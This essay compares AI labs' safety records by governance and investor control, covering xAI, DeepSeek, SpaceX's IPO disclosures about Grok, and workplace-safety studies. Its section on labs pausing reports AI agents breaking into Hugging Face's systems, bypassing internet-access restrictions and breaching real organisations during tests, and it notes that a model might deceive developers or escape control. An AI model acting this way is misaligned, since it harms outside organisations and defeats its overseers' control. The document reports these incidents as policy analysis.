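If labs are grouped only by voting control, Google DeepMind and Meta belong with xAI and DeepSeek. Moving them raises the shielded group's average grade to 1.11 and lowers the investor-backed group's to 1.40, which cuts the gap from 0.92 points to 0.29. The remaining gap depends on Anthropic. Without it, the investor-backed group averages 1.09, slightly below the shielded group.

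Google differs from xAI in that its two founders must agree to use their voting majority, and neither runs the company. But reviewers could not work out which body inside Google DeepMind could stop a release over its executives' objections, so founder control may matter there too.

Investors in Anthropic and OpenAI, the two labs with the highest scores, have less formal power than investors normally do. Anthropic's trust was set up so that people without a stake in the company could put safety ahead of profit, and shareholders can change the arrangement only with a very large majority. At OpenAI, a committee of the foundation's board oversees safety and can reverse a decision by the company's leaders. Investors still have influence because both labs need enormous sums of further funding from them. At xAI and DeepSeek, nobody other than the founder has the authority to say no, though someone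 who is not an investor could fill that role.

Investors can weaken such a body. In November 2023 OpenAI's non-profit board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Microsoft, the company's largest investor, offered to hire OpenAI's staff, and nearly all of them threatened to go. Altman returned within five days. The board had full legal power over OpenAI but could not enforce its decision against investors and staff.

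### Labs under the same government

Labs in different countries differ in law and custom as well as in who controls them, so it helps to compare labs within each country. xAI came last of the five American labs, and DeepSeek came last of the three Chinese ones. If control had nothing to do with the ranking, xAI would finish last one time in five, DeepSeek one time in three, and both together about one time in fifteen. That is suggestive, but the one-in-fifteen figure understates the role of chance because the pattern was noticed after the results were known.

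The Chinese comparison is more useful, because the three companies face the same regulators and none had published a safety framework when the panel met. Z.ai and Alibaba are both publicly traded. Z.ai told the institute that its safety team has more than ten technical staff and that the company keeps logs of all internal use of its models for at least 30 days. Reviewers credited Alibaba with disclosing how often its models misbehave and with scoring better than expected on safety benchmarks.

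Z.ai leads DeepSeek partly because it answered the survey. But it skipped the questions on whistleblowing and said that its strategy for extreme risks is internal.

The gap is also new. In December 2025, DeepSeek scored 1.02, slightly above Alibaba's 0.98 and only 0.10 behind Z.ai. Liang controlled the company just as completely then, so his control could explain why DeepSeek scores low in general, but not why it fell from level with its Chinese rivals to well behind them in six months.

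Mistral is the clearest counterexample to the idea that investors make labs careful. It has raised money repeatedly, and the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML became its largest shareholder in 2025, with about 11%. It also operates in the European Union, which has the strictest AI law of the three regions. At Seoul it promised to publish a safety framework, but it had not done so by June 2026. Its investors could presumably have asked for one, and either did not or failed to get it. According to the Future of Life Institute, Mistral's leaders consistently play down the risks of the most capable AI.

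### Safe Superintelligence, the lab nobody can grade

The index does not include Safe Superintelligence, the lab with the strongest promise of insulation from commercial pressure. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded it in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. They planned to make only one product, a safe superintelligence, and to sell nothing before it was ready. They argued that a company without products has no launch dates to meet and no quarterly sales to protect.

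This is a purer version of the argument for shielding than anything at xAI or DeepSeek, but it still depended on outside investors' money. The company raised $1 billion in 2024 and reportedly $2 billion more in 2025, from backers including Andreessen Horowitz and Sequoia, which also invested in xAI. It has not published how its votes are divided, so its insulation rests on the founders' word and on investors who understood the arrangement when they invested. One of the founders, Gross, left for Meta in 2025. Investors with that much money in a company without revenue will eventually want a return.

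By the end of that year, Safe Superintelligence had released no model or safety framework, and had published little beyond its founding statement and a few short notices. The institute picks companies mainly by how their public models rank on Arena, a website where users compare chatbots' answers, so a lab without a public model has no ranking. DeepSeek had no model in the top ten when the institute chose its companies in April, but the staff kept it for one more edition because of its sustained research. California wouldn't require Safe Superintelligence to publish a safety framework until its annual revenue passed $500 million.

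A lab that never releases anything cannot harm the public through a chatbot, so a missing grade is less alarming today than an F would be. The risk is that a very capable model could deceive its developers or escape their control inside the company, before any customer saw it. A founder who releases only one finished product also misses the warnings that come from many people using weaker versions. Outsiders cannot check whether Sutskever is as careful as he says.

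### Promises to pause

A lab's willingness to stop tests its discipline more directly than its paperwork does. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, the top four labs in the index, have all weakened earlier promises to stop if a model became too dangerous. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took this as a sign that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had built a lasting replacement. The Future of Life Institute traces the changes through successive versions of the companies' frameworks.

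| Lab | Earlier promise | Current wording | Who decides on a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Pause on its own if its safeguards are inadequate | Consider a pause, depending on what competitors do | The chief executive and a designated safety officer; in some cases the board and the trust as well |
| OpenAI | Deploy only models whose risk is "medium" or lower after safeguards | Halt development of a "critical" model until it has specified safeguards, but perhaps relax its requirements if a rival releases a risky system without comparable ones | Company leaders, whom a board committee can reverse |
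| Google DeepMind | Put development or deployment on hold | No such commitment | Unspecified "governance" bodies |
| Meta | Stop work on a "critical" model; do not release a "high" risk one | Continue in both cases, with safeguards | The chief AI officer; no stated power for the board |

These four companies answer to a trust, a foundation, a pair of founders and a single founder, yet all moved in the same direction. That fits the theory that competition matters more than who owns a lab. Anthropic and OpenAI both mention rivals in their new wording. One reviewer thought Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", because every developer can now cite it.

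Anthropic kept one check that has no equivalent in xAI's published framework. If its case for going ahead rests largely on rivals' models being riskier, the board and the trust must both explicitly approve the decision. By Stein's reasoning about short-term pressure, a company would be most tempted to fool itself with this argument, so requiring a second opinion here is sensible.

xAI's wording became firmer in June, but a promise to stop at a line that nobody else can see costs very little. DeepSeek had made no public promise to hold back a dangerous model before its policy of December 2026.

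In June 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each endorsed having the option to slow or pause the development of the most capable models, and Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, had also said he would support a pause. All three made their support conditional on well-funded companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopping together on terms that others could verify. The proposals did not specify what would trigger a pause or who would judge when to lift it.

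### Who actually stopped

Several labs paused work in 2026, though only briefly. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then suspended part of its latest models' training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until August 28. In September, after an agent bypassed restrictions on its internet access, OpenAI announced a wider pause covering its most capable models. The Wall Street Journal reported that month that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its permitted limits in internal tests.

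Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests. It halted outside evaluations of its models' hacking ability and suspended the riskier parts of its training for several weeks.

These decisions probably cost the companies money, and investors did not prevent them, but there is no sign that investors asked for them either. The delays were also brief, given the calls for restraint at the time. Zvi's newsletter *AI #195*, published the day Anthropic listed its shares, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra was on the market before the end of the year.

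Anthropic judged Fable 5 safe and released it in June. Days later, the American Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend access on national security grounds. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol later faced similar restrictions. A founder who held every vote in his company would also have had to obey such an order.

Meta is the best evidence that a founder whom nobody can outvote may choose caution. Zuckerberg said in September that the company had delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns. No shareholder could have stopped him from releasing it. He also suggested that the industry as a whole had no need to slow down, so his decision applied only to that model. Meta was not leading the race, so it would have had less to lose from a delay than OpenAI.

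Neither xAI nor DeepSeek is publicly known to have paused training or shelved a model for safety reasons in 2026. xAI limited image editing in January, but the limits applied to one feature and came after the harm had become public. It kept releasing new Grok models in the second half of the year.

The absence of pauses at these two labs is weak evidence of how careful they are. OpenAI and Anthropic paused after accidents, so ranking labs by their number of pauses would favor those with the most accidents. Weaker models cause fewer accidents of this kind, and DeepSeek's models trail the best American ones. A lab can also avoid pausing by not looking for problems or by keeping quiet about those it finds. Outsiders learned about OpenAI's and Anthropic's incidents partly because the companies reported them.

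In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay arguing that the industry should pace its progress and proposing that labs let independent evaluators work inside them. OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed to match that commitment. Zvi's *AI #197* reports that OpenAI has since allowed at least some form of embedded evaluators. Amodei has also published a second essay listing steps that Anthropic has taken alone.

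Musk replied to the first essay that "Dario is right". He could act on that belief more easily than Altman or Amodei, who both have to satisfy boards and keep investors. He needed nobody's permission to slow xAI down or give evaluators access, but xAI is not known to have done either.

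## What changed when outside investors arrived in 2026

Musk and Liang both took large sums from new outside investors in June 2026. If outside investors affect how careful a lab is, both labs' behavior should have changed after that month. This is a weak test, because it covers two companies over about six months, and neither founder gave the new investors enough votes to stop him. The investments could still change how much outsiders knew and how soon each founder would need money again.

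The comparison is even harder because new laws and official rules arrived in the same year and because some of xAI's improvements came before the listing.

| 2026 | xAI | DeepSeek | Laws and official rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | Limits image editing after the scandal | | California's AI act takes effect |
| April | Publishes a model card for Grok 4.20 | Releases V4 Pro | |
| May | Agrees to let CAISI test models before release | | |
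| June | SpaceX lists its shares; xAI rewrites its safety framework | Closes its first outside round | |
| August | | | EU fines for developers due to begin |
| September | | | China issues the third version of its governance framework |
| October | | V4.1 Flash-1017 does better than earlier V4 models in several safety tests | |
| December | OpenAI agrees to keep supplying SpaceX's coding tool | Publishes a summary of its first safety framework | |

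The listing itself cannot have caused the model card or the agreement with CAISI, though a company that is about to sell shares may improve its safety practices beforehand. Changes in the second half of the year have at least two possible causes.

### What SpaceX told buyers about Grok

American securities law requires companies selling shares to the public to list their business risks, so SpaceX had to describe the problems with Grok. Reuters saw a draft of the prospectus in April, according to CNA's *SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt market*. SpaceX acknowledged allegations that people had used its AI products to make explicit images without consent and sexualised images of children. It warned that investigations could lead to lawsuits and to "loss of access to certain markets, which has occurred in the past", presumably referring to bans such as those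 in Indonesia and Malaysia. Reuters could not tell whether regulators might shut out only xAI or all of SpaceX.

The first public version of SpaceX's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) followed on May 20. In it, SpaceX named two of Grok's looser settings, "Spicy" for images and "Unhinged" for voice, and said they might be "more irreverent and harsher than our standard offerings" (PC Gamer, *SpaceX has listed Grok's 'spicy' mode as a risk*). It listed misinformation and "potential nonconsensual or exploitative imagery" among the possible results (Gizmodo, *MechaHitler Is SpaceX's Problem Now*). By December 2025, the company had set aside $530 million for potential litigation losses, partly because of complaints about Grok's sexualised images (*SpaceX Listed Grok’s ‘Spicy’ Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing*).

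Much of what SpaceX described as a possibility had already happened. OECD's *SpaceX Faces Legal and Reputational Fallout Over Grok AI's Explicit Content* (2026), an entry in a database of AI harms, therefore classes the matter as an incident rather than a potential risk.

Listing a risk does not oblige a company to reduce it. CNA points out that such warnings also help protect the company from later legal claims, since shareholders could have read about the danger before they bought. SpaceX could therefore meet its disclosure duty by describing Spicy mode and leaving it switched on. A week before Reuters reported on the draft, NBC News found that Grok was still publicly making sexualised images, some of them of actors and pop stars.

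### Letters from people who wanted investors to act

In May, shortly before the prospectus became public, a letter from former OpenAI staff and several non-profits urged investors to demand a safety and governance plan from SpaceX. Guidelight AI Standards signed the letter, according to WIRED. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, and Page Hedley, a former OpenAI policy adviser, founded the donor-funded group to improve safety practices at the leading labs. Encode AI, The Midas Project and Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology also signed.

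The signatories appealed to investors' self-interest, arguing that xAI's poor safety record could complicate how investors saw the combined company. But they were non-profits with no large holding to vote or sell, so they needed big investors to take up their demand. None appears to have done so, and SpaceX does not appear to have replied. SpaceX's warnings about Grok can't have been a response to the letter, because Reuters had seen a draft of them a month earlier.

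xAI did publish a new safety framework about six weeks after the letter. The EU's approaching power to fine developers is a better explanation for it. The framework also did little for the governance half of the request, because nobody outside Musk's control gained a say over releases.

Some large investors wrote to SpaceX, mainly about their own rights. In *Letter to SpaceX re: IPO*, Levine, DiNapoli and Frost, senior officials who oversee public pension money in New York and California, objected to Musk's permanent extra votes, the rule that he cannot be removed without his consent, and the limits on shareholder lawsuits. They also explained that their funds could not simply avoid SpaceX, because much of their money is in index funds, which buy every company in a stock index. If the main indexes admit SpaceX, these pension funds will own it whatever they think of its governance, and they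 will find it hard to sell.

SOC Investment Group, which advises union-affiliated pension funds, came closest to raising a safety issue. It had already warned buyers about SpaceX's valuation, transparency and governance, according to Law360's *Activist Warns SpaceX Investors Over Valuation, Governance*. Four days after trading began, it complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission that SpaceX's IPO filing omitted the departure of most of xAI's co-founders between February and late March. Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (2026) reports that SOC also pointed to a March post in which Musk said xAI was "being rebuilt from the foundations up".

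The departures mattered for safety because they included Jimmy Ba, who had led both research and safety work (Nolan, 2026, *X-odus*). In the June version of the prospectus, SpaceX warned in general terms that "continued turnover" could hurt morale and create other challenges for its AI business. SOC, which owned no SpaceX shares, wanted SpaceX to consider whether xAI was still worth the $250 billion at which the February deal had valued it. A cut to that value in SpaceX's accounts would have shown shareholders that the lost staff mattered to the business, but not what their leaving meant for safety. SpaceX did not immediately respond to Bloomberg.

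Before buying SpaceX shares, investors could read about Grok's images, the investigations, Musk's control and Devin Kim's new lawsuit. LatestLY's *Elon Musk’s xAI Sued by Former Engineer Over Grok Safety Whistleblowing Claims* links to reports that investors had offered more than $250 billion, over three times the $75 billion SpaceX first set out to raise, and that the price stayed at $135 a share.

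### Grok in SpaceX's accounts and share price

In its first quarterly report, published on August 4, SpaceX disclosed that it had set aside $354 million for lawsuits whose cost was "probable and reasonably estimable" (MLex, *SpaceX, xAI disclose $354 million in accruals for probable litigation losses*, 2026). The lawsuits and investigations in the report concern Grok's sexualised images, as well as privacy and patents (Swift, *SpaceX details $350 million in probable litigation losses over AI, privacy, IP*, 2026).

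The sum is lower than December's $530 million. A reserve shrinks when a company pays claims or expects to lose less, and the totals alone don't show which happened here. The reserve also doesn't cover everything Grok may cost, because it leaves out claims too uncertain to estimate, and Virginia and Oregon did not sue until November. Still, xAI published no such figure while it was private. Shareholders can now see roughly what SpaceX expects to pay for past harm, though the reserve doesn't measure how often Grok still causes harm.

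The share price fell that evening for a different reason. SpaceX had spent $18.4 billion on capital investment in the second quarter, more than investors expected, mainly because of AI. The shares fell as much as 8.8% in after-hours trading, according to The Irish Times' *SpaceX’s AI splurge puts damper on debut earnings after IPO* (2026). For a company worth about $1.6 trillion, that is a loss of up to $140 billion, or about 400 times the litigation reserve. The reserve would cover less than two days of capital spending at that quarter's rate. Analysts on the earnings call asked about AI and Starlink plans, robotics and a rocket's heat shield, but the article mentions no question about Grok's safety.

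Later in the year the shares fell about 7% in one day as investors weighed a possible merger with Tesla, leaving them down about 8.5% since the listing, according to Asianet Newsable. News about Grok's safety does not appear to have caused a fall of similar size.

Investors may soon have more influence over Musk than they had in June. At the second quarter's rate, capital spending would use up the money from the listing in less than five quarters, compared with two years at the first quarter's rate. SpaceX also owed $29.1 billion at the end of March, and its lenders can demand early repayment if it breaks the terms of its loans.

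If investors use this influence, they seem likely to ask for lower AI spending. By Stein's reasoning, managers would then cut safety work before they cut data centres.

Shareholders have little chance of pressing Musk in other ways. No proposal about Grok appears to have reached SpaceX's shareholders, and the first annual meeting since the listing will probably be in 2027. The company's rules also prohibit investor class actions and send disputes to the Texas Business Court or to arbitration, according to Law360's *SpaceX May Not Escape Shareholder Suits' Orbit So Easily*. Small investors can seldom afford to sue alone. Arbitration is usually private, so any evidence about Grok that emerged there might never become public. Lawyers told Law360 that shareholders will certainly challenge these rules in court, and that SpaceX could face an impractical number of separate arbitrations.

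There is no good evidence on whether xAI has rebuilt its safety staff. The known losses came before the listing. Kim describes safety staff leaving, and Nolan also counted two co-founders and at least six other researchers who left within a few weeks in early 2026. SpaceX has since promoted Grok heavily to businesses, but the size of its safety team is not public.

### DeepSeek after its first outside round

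Press accounts of DeepSeek's June round mention no safety condition, right for investors to see test results or duty to report incidents to them. The contract is private, so such terms could exist. But the reported terms strongly favour Liang, so any investors who won a safety clause must have valued it more than votes or the right to sell.

The state-backed fund was in the best position to ask DeepSeek for safety changes because it kept its votes, but the state can already press DeepSeek as its regulator. Tencent had a different reason to care about safety, because it had put DeepSeek's R1 into its own apps in early 2025 and would share the blame for dangerous answers. But since the weights are open, Tencent could retrain the model or add filters itself, as Huawei did, without asking DeepSeek.

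DeepSeek's safety practices changed after the funding round. V4.1 Flash-1017 did better than earlier V4 models in several of Fangcun's tests in October, and in December DeepSeek announced its first safety framework. Other explanations fit both changes better than investor influence, though investors may have encouraged them. New models often improve on old ones, and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 had done better than V4 Pro on several safety tests by July. The framework partly follows the European code and came less than three months after China's latest official guidance on severe risks.

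One part of the framework would suit investors, because DeepSeek may now keep the weights of its strongest models private and so charge for access that it used to give away. But the framework is mainly meant to let DeepSeek keep publishing weights, as Liang had told investors it would. Investors also have no reserved seat on the ethics committee that approves riskier releases. If they had bargained for influence over safety, a seat there would have been an obvious request.

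### OpenAI's threat to withdraw its models

SpaceX wanted OpenAI's models, and OpenAI could refuse to supply them. On August 14 SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor, a popular AI coding tool that lets users choose among several companies' models. Two weeks later OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying its models to Cursor. According to The Standard, OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would follow its terms of service.

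OpenAI justified its doubt by recalling that Twitter had broken its contract with OpenAI after Musk bought it, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*. OpenAI set the cutoff for November 12, the longest notice the contract allowed, and said it would give Cursor no new models. Even after the cutoff, developers could have kept using OpenAI's models in Cursor by paying OpenAI directly at its standard prices, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*.

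When November 12 came, OpenAI extended the access without setting a new date. On December 2 the two companies announced an agreement that keeps OpenAI's models in the tool, which SpaceX had just renamed Grok Build, and gives more developers access to OpenAI's most advanced model, Astra. OpenAI said that "important technical progress" by both teams had made the agreement possible, and that it includes stronger protections on how OpenAI's models and their outputs can be used. Neither company has published the protections.

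The mention of outputs probably refers to distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. OpenAI's terms forbid customers from using it to build competing models. SpaceX lists distillation of its own technology by competitors among the risks in its prospectus.

If the protections work as described, OpenAI took about three months to get a limit on Musk's company that no shareholder could have imposed. But the limit mainly protects OpenAI's property. Neither company has announced anything that would make Grok safer, and outsiders can't check whether SpaceX keeps to the terms.

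OpenAI also had reasons to settle. TechCrunch speculated, according to Clubic, that OpenAI did not want to lose a popular outlet while it was trying to raise revenue before its own listing, and that SpaceX would like OpenAI to rent space in its data centres. A supplier that needs a sale has trouble holding out, as does an investor afraid of missing a popular share offering.

### Governments, customers, app stores and insurers

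The best evidence that outside pressure changed what these labs do comes from governments that could close a market. In January 2026 xAI restricted Grok's image editing within days of the bans in Indonesia and Malaysia, and it blocked revealing pictures only where they were illegal. If xAI had mainly been responding to investors or its own conscience, it would have had little reason to limit the block to those places. The change was still incomplete.

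SpaceX's merger with xAI may have given regulators more power over Grok. In August 2024, Brazil's Supreme Court froze Starlink's Brazilian assets because X had allegedly broken Brazilian law, although X and SpaceX were then separate companies with the same controlling owner. The court also blocked X in Brazil, and X complied within weeks. SpaceX now warns shareholders that other governments could do the same. Because X, Grok and Starlink now belong to one company, a court can more easily penalize Starlink, SpaceX's only profitable business, over Grok.

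DeepSeek also responded to a regulator, revising its privacy policy after South Korea suspended its app. The app returned to Korean app stores in April 2025. These cases all concerned images, illegal posts or personal data. No government is known to have threatened either lab's access to a market over weapons advice or loss of control.

The American government has made very little use of its power as a buyer. Its agencies supplied about a fifth of SpaceX's revenue in 2025, and they can end contracts at will or bar a company from bidding. But the Pentagon adopted Grok soon after the image scandal, and it may depend too much on SpaceX to threaten the company easily. SpaceX warned in the prospectus that it might launch its own AI satellites ahead of government payloads.

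Business customers should have some influence, because SpaceX admits that it has fewer AI customers than some competitors. Some customers are getting more control over how Grok behaves in their own offices. In autumn 2026 SpaceX announced more than 130 partners, including Nvidia and the data company Snowflake, that will help companies adopt Grok. A Snowflake executive told Asianet Newsable that his company's platform would hold Grok's actions to a customer's rules and keep strict audit trails. Snowflake adds these controls around Grok, so they don't affect people who encounter Grok on X.

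Anthropic, which rents computing power from SpaceX, is a much larger customer. It publishes stricter safety rules than xAI and could have made its payments depend on xAI's conduct, but there is no sign that it tried. It needs the computers, and such a demand from a direct competitor might also raise antitrust questions.

Apple and Google could have cut off most phone users by removing Grok and X from their app stores. American lawmakers asked them to do so during the image scandal, according to CNA, but there is no public sign that either company did.

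Insurers could in principle charge a careless lab more or refuse to cover it. They have little such leverage over SpaceX, at least on computer security, because the company pays for losses from data breaches and cyberattacks out of its own funds, according to what it told investors.

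## What studies of other industries say about investor pressure and safety

Economists can study how investors affect safety by comparing thousands of ordinary companies, which is not possible with two AI labs that took outside money in the same month. Most of the evidence comes from the United States, where employers have to log worker injuries. Researchers match these logs with company accounts to see whether injuries rise when money is short or investors are impatient.

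### Earnings targets and debt

Financial analysts forecast what each listed company will earn, and share prices can fall sharply when a company narrowly misses the forecast. eBay's shares fell 22% when its earnings for the last quarter of 2004 came in one cent a share below the forecast. Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, compared companies that met the forecast or only just beat it, many of which had probably strained to do so, with companies that missed it or beat it comfortably.

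The study covers 868 firms and 35,350 yearly records from individual workplaces between 2002 and 2011, according to the researchers' own article, reposted by Metroforensics (2017). At companies that narrowly met earnings forecasts, about one worker in 24 was injured each year, compared with one in 27 at other companies (OHS Insider's *New study finds efforts meet financial benchmarks may undermine safety*). After adjusting for other differences, the researchers estimated that the injury rate was 5% to 15% higher at the companies that narrowly met forecasts.

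According to *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017), companies under pressure to meet earnings expectations have more injuries because they seem to save on things like training and supervision, and their staff work faster or longer. The link was weaker in highly unionised industries, in states where injuries cost employers more in compensation, and at firms with many government contracts, which a bad safety record can put at risk. If the link were a coincidence, there would be no obvious reason for it to weaken in those cases. The main weakness is that no outside event put some companies under pressure and spared others, so the companies that meet their earnings targets may differ from the rest in ways the data don't record.

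Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, studied 2,251 listed companies from 2002 to 2009. When a company's debt rose by about 22% of its assets, its workplaces had 5.6% more injuries the following year. Injuries were not associated with later debt, which makes it less likely that injuries were causing companies to borrow more.

Cohn and Wardlaw also used three events that changed companies' cash for reasons unrelated to safety. A 2004 tax holiday let American companies bring foreign profits home at 5.25% instead of 35%. In 2007 and 2008 credit became scarce, which hurt companies whose loans fell due then. Rising oil prices gave oil producers more cash to spend on their other businesses. In all three cases, injuries fell at companies that gained money and rose at those that lost it. They estimate that a typical swing in cash flow (one standard deviation) changes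 the injury rate by 8% to 12%.

The tax test gives the clearest evidence, because injury rates at the companies that benefited from the tax change and at those that did not had moved almost identically before 2004. The oil test covers only 150 workplaces owned by 19 companies, and in the credit test the two groups' injury rates were already moving differently before the crisis. Cohn and Wardlaw argue that a hidden factor would have to produce the same result by accident in all three tests. An earlier study by Filer and Golbe, however, found fewer safety violations at companies with more debt, which fits Jensen's view that debt imposes discipline. Cohn and Wardlaw point out that its sample was small and that it counted violations instead of injuries.

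Lenders can also press a company directly once it breaks a condition of its loan. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) presents evidence that the resulting cost-cutting makes work more dangerous for ordinary employees. Musk's votes do not protect SpaceX from this pressure, because lenders get their rights from a contract.

### A buyout study in steps

Private-equity buyouts come closest to an experiment in shielding managers from the stock market. A fund buys all the shares of a listed company, usually with a lot of borrowed money, and runs it privately for some years before selling it. Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw (2020) examined buyouts from 1997 to 2007 in *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety*.

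American injury rates had been falling for decades, so the researchers could not just compare injuries before and after each buyout. They studied 395 workplaces, belonging to 114 bought-out companies, that had injury records from both the four years before the buyout and the four years after. They matched each one with up to five workplaces of similar size in the same narrow industry that no fund had bought. Then they calculated the difference between the two groups' changes in injury rate.

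In a made-up example, injuries fall from 6.7 to 5.2 per 100 workers at a bought-out warehouse, and from 6.4 to 5.8 at similar warehouses that were not bought out. The bought-out warehouse improved by 1.5, but 0.6 of that would probably have happened anyway, which leaves 0.9 to attribute to the buyout. The actual estimates ranged from 0.74 to 1.00 fewer injuries per 100 employees, or 11% to 15% of the rate before the buyout.

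The comparison is valid only if the two groups would have moved in parallel without the buyouts. Cohn and colleagues found no sign that they were diverging beforehand. The improvement appeared in the second year, which is plausible if new routines take time to work. To check whether the new owners were simply recording fewer injuries, the researchers also looked at surprise visits by government inspectors, who became 22% to 29% less likely to find a serious violation. The method can't rule out that funds choose companies whose operations were about to improve.

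The reason safety improved is less clear. Injuries fell more at companies that many analysts had followed and whose big shareholders had traded often, which suggests that relief from short-term pressure helped. A former buyout executive told the researchers that funds sometimes planned for two years of lower earnings, and that "you don't have that luxury in a public environment". In a 2018 draft of *Private equity buyouts and workplace safety*, the three economists fairly confidently attributed the improvement to this relief. By 2020 they called any such conclusion speculative, because analysts also tend to follow larger companies.

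Managers also said the new owners supervised them more closely, collecting more data on daily operations, in some cases including injuries, and holding them accountable for it. When a company's injury rate fell further, its owners were more likely to be able to list it on the stock market, usually the most profitable way to sell. Injuries did not change after buyouts of companies that were already private, but that sample had only 108 workplaces, too few to detect a moderate change.

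### Coal mines and the people who own them

The studies so far deal mostly with sprains, cuts and falls. In the working paper *Is Public Equity Deadly?*, Gilje and Wittry (2021) studied rarer and worse accidents in American coal mines, and owners who hold a company outright. They followed 4,257 mines with 1,411 owners, 68 of which were listed on the stock market at some point. They compared each mine with itself before and after its owner's status changed, so the type of coal and the mining method stayed the same.

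Federal mine inspectors rate each violation by how likely it is to cause an accident. When a mine passed to a listed company, or its owner went public, violations in the least likely category rose by 57%, while the more dangerous categories showed no clear change. Deaths rose by about 0.1 per mine per year, more than four times the average rate of 0.022. The mines also produced 13% more coal per working hour. Gilje and Wittry think that managers of listed firms accepted more small risks in exchange for higher output, and that a few of those risks led to deaths.

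The whole effect came from years when coal prices were falling. Gilje and Wittry's explanation is that scattered shareholders, unlike a private owner, can't easily tell whether profits fell because of bad luck or bad management, so managers fear for their jobs and push for production.

Deaths are so rare that the estimate must depend on a small number of accidents, and a mine that a listed company buys also gets new management and often a larger parent. According to *Does Sunlight Kill Germs?* (2022), regulators watch listed companies more strictly than private ones, so some of the extra violations may be minor faults that a more lenient inspector would not have written up. Gilje and Wittry got similar results when they counted violations per inspection, which partly addresses this concern, and stricter inspection cannot explain the deaths.

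Their findings on private owners are the most relevant to founder control. Listing made a difference only at mines near the company's headquarters, which fits the idea that private owners take more care when they live among the miners. When the government moved an inspection office farther away, listed companies' mines committed more violations and produced more coal, while private companies' mines did not change. This supports trusting a controlling owner who is likely to meet the families of the people he puts at risk. Musk fits neither group, since SpaceX is listed but its shareholders cannot remove him. Liang is closer to the private mine owner, though the people a DeepSeek model might harm could be anywhere.

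### When outside attention makes companies safer

Other researchers have found that being listed on the stock market improves safety. *Does Sunlight Kill Germs?* reports that listed firms had fewer injuries than comparable private ones. The press covered listed firms' safety problems more, and when local newspapers closed, injuries rose more at those firms. The closures are useful evidence of the effect of press coverage because a factory's safety record seldom causes a newspaper to close.

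Analysts may also help. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?*, by Bradley, Mao and Zhang, found lower injury rates at firms that more analysts followed. These firms also invested more in safety and were more likely to write safety clauses into their chief executives' pay contracts. In the journal version, the link was stronger at firms with weak internal governance. SpaceX fits that description, but the analysts on its first earnings call do not appear to have asked about Grok's safety.

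Disclosure seems to improve safety even at companies that already answer to investors. Gilje and Wittry cite a 2017 study by Christensen and colleagues of a rule in the Dodd-Frank financial reforms that required listed mine owners to include their safety records in their financial reports. Safety improved afterwards, and output per worker fell. The records were already public, so the rule mainly made investors more likely to see them.

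These results conflict less with the coal study than they seem to. In the coal data, too, ordinary injuries did not clearly change once Gilje and Wittry allowed for differences between mines. Attention from investors and the press may reduce the accidents people see regularly, while pressure for results may increase risks that usually cause no harm. No study here tests both claims on the same companies, so this is only a guess.

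Having plenty of money does not always make a company careful either. In *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety*, Charles, Johnson and colleagues (2022) studied how changes in world prices affected safety at American metal mines. Higher prices led to substantially more injuries and more breaches of safety rules, because every hour lost to precautions then cost more. Events that raised only a mine's cash flow reduced injuries, but when prices rose, the harm from higher demand outweighed the benefit of the extra cash.

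### How far the results apply to AI

The average workplace in Cohn and Wardlaw's data had 353 employees and an injury rate of about 4%, or roughly 15 injuries a year. A manager who cuts training there will see the result fairly soon. An AI lab that skips testing whether its model helps people make biological weapons will probably see no effect, even if the test mattered. Cohn and Wardlaw note that even ordinary serious accidents are rare enough to make safety spending hard to justify to investors, and the problem is much worse for accidents that have never happened. If the coal result is right, shareholder pressure does the most damage where dangers are rare, which would make the case for shielding stronger in AI than the injury studies suggest.

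The second difference weakens the case for shielding. Workplace injuries cost the employer money through lost time, insurance and higher wages for dangerous jobs. Cohn and Wardlaw put the cost at very roughly $99,000 per injury. A patient owner therefore gains from safety, and the buyout funds apparently did. Severe harm from AI would fall mostly on people outside the company, so patience alone gives a founder much less reason to prevent it.

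Some evidence suggests that financial pressure endangers customers as well as workers. Cohn and Wardlaw cite studies in which airlines with thinner profit margins had more serious accidents, and another in which companies with more debt were more likely to recall products, though Cohn and colleagues mention that restaurants got better health ratings after buyouts. But airlines and restaurants lose business when people are hurt, and inspectors visit them. Nobody inspects AI labs the way federal officials inspect underground coal mines, which they visit at least four times a year.

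The buyout result is the least applicable to these labs. Managers of bought-out companies no longer answered to the stock market, but they had a new owner who watched them closely, could dismiss them and wanted to sell a better company within a few years. Musk and Liang have neither pressure, so the 11% to 15% fall in injuries is not a forecast for their labs. If close supervision caused most of that fall, a founder who supervises himself would get little of the benefit.

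The link between financial pressure and safety carries over best to AI labs, because it does not depend on who controls the company. Several datasets, with different flaws, link debt, lost cash flow and tight earnings targets to less safety. A lab that is short of funds should therefore worry outsiders even if its founder has every vote. The money from SpaceX's listing should help, but it arrived during a boom in demand for AI, when each week of delay costs a lab more. In the metal mines, the effect of a boom was stronger than the effect of having more money.

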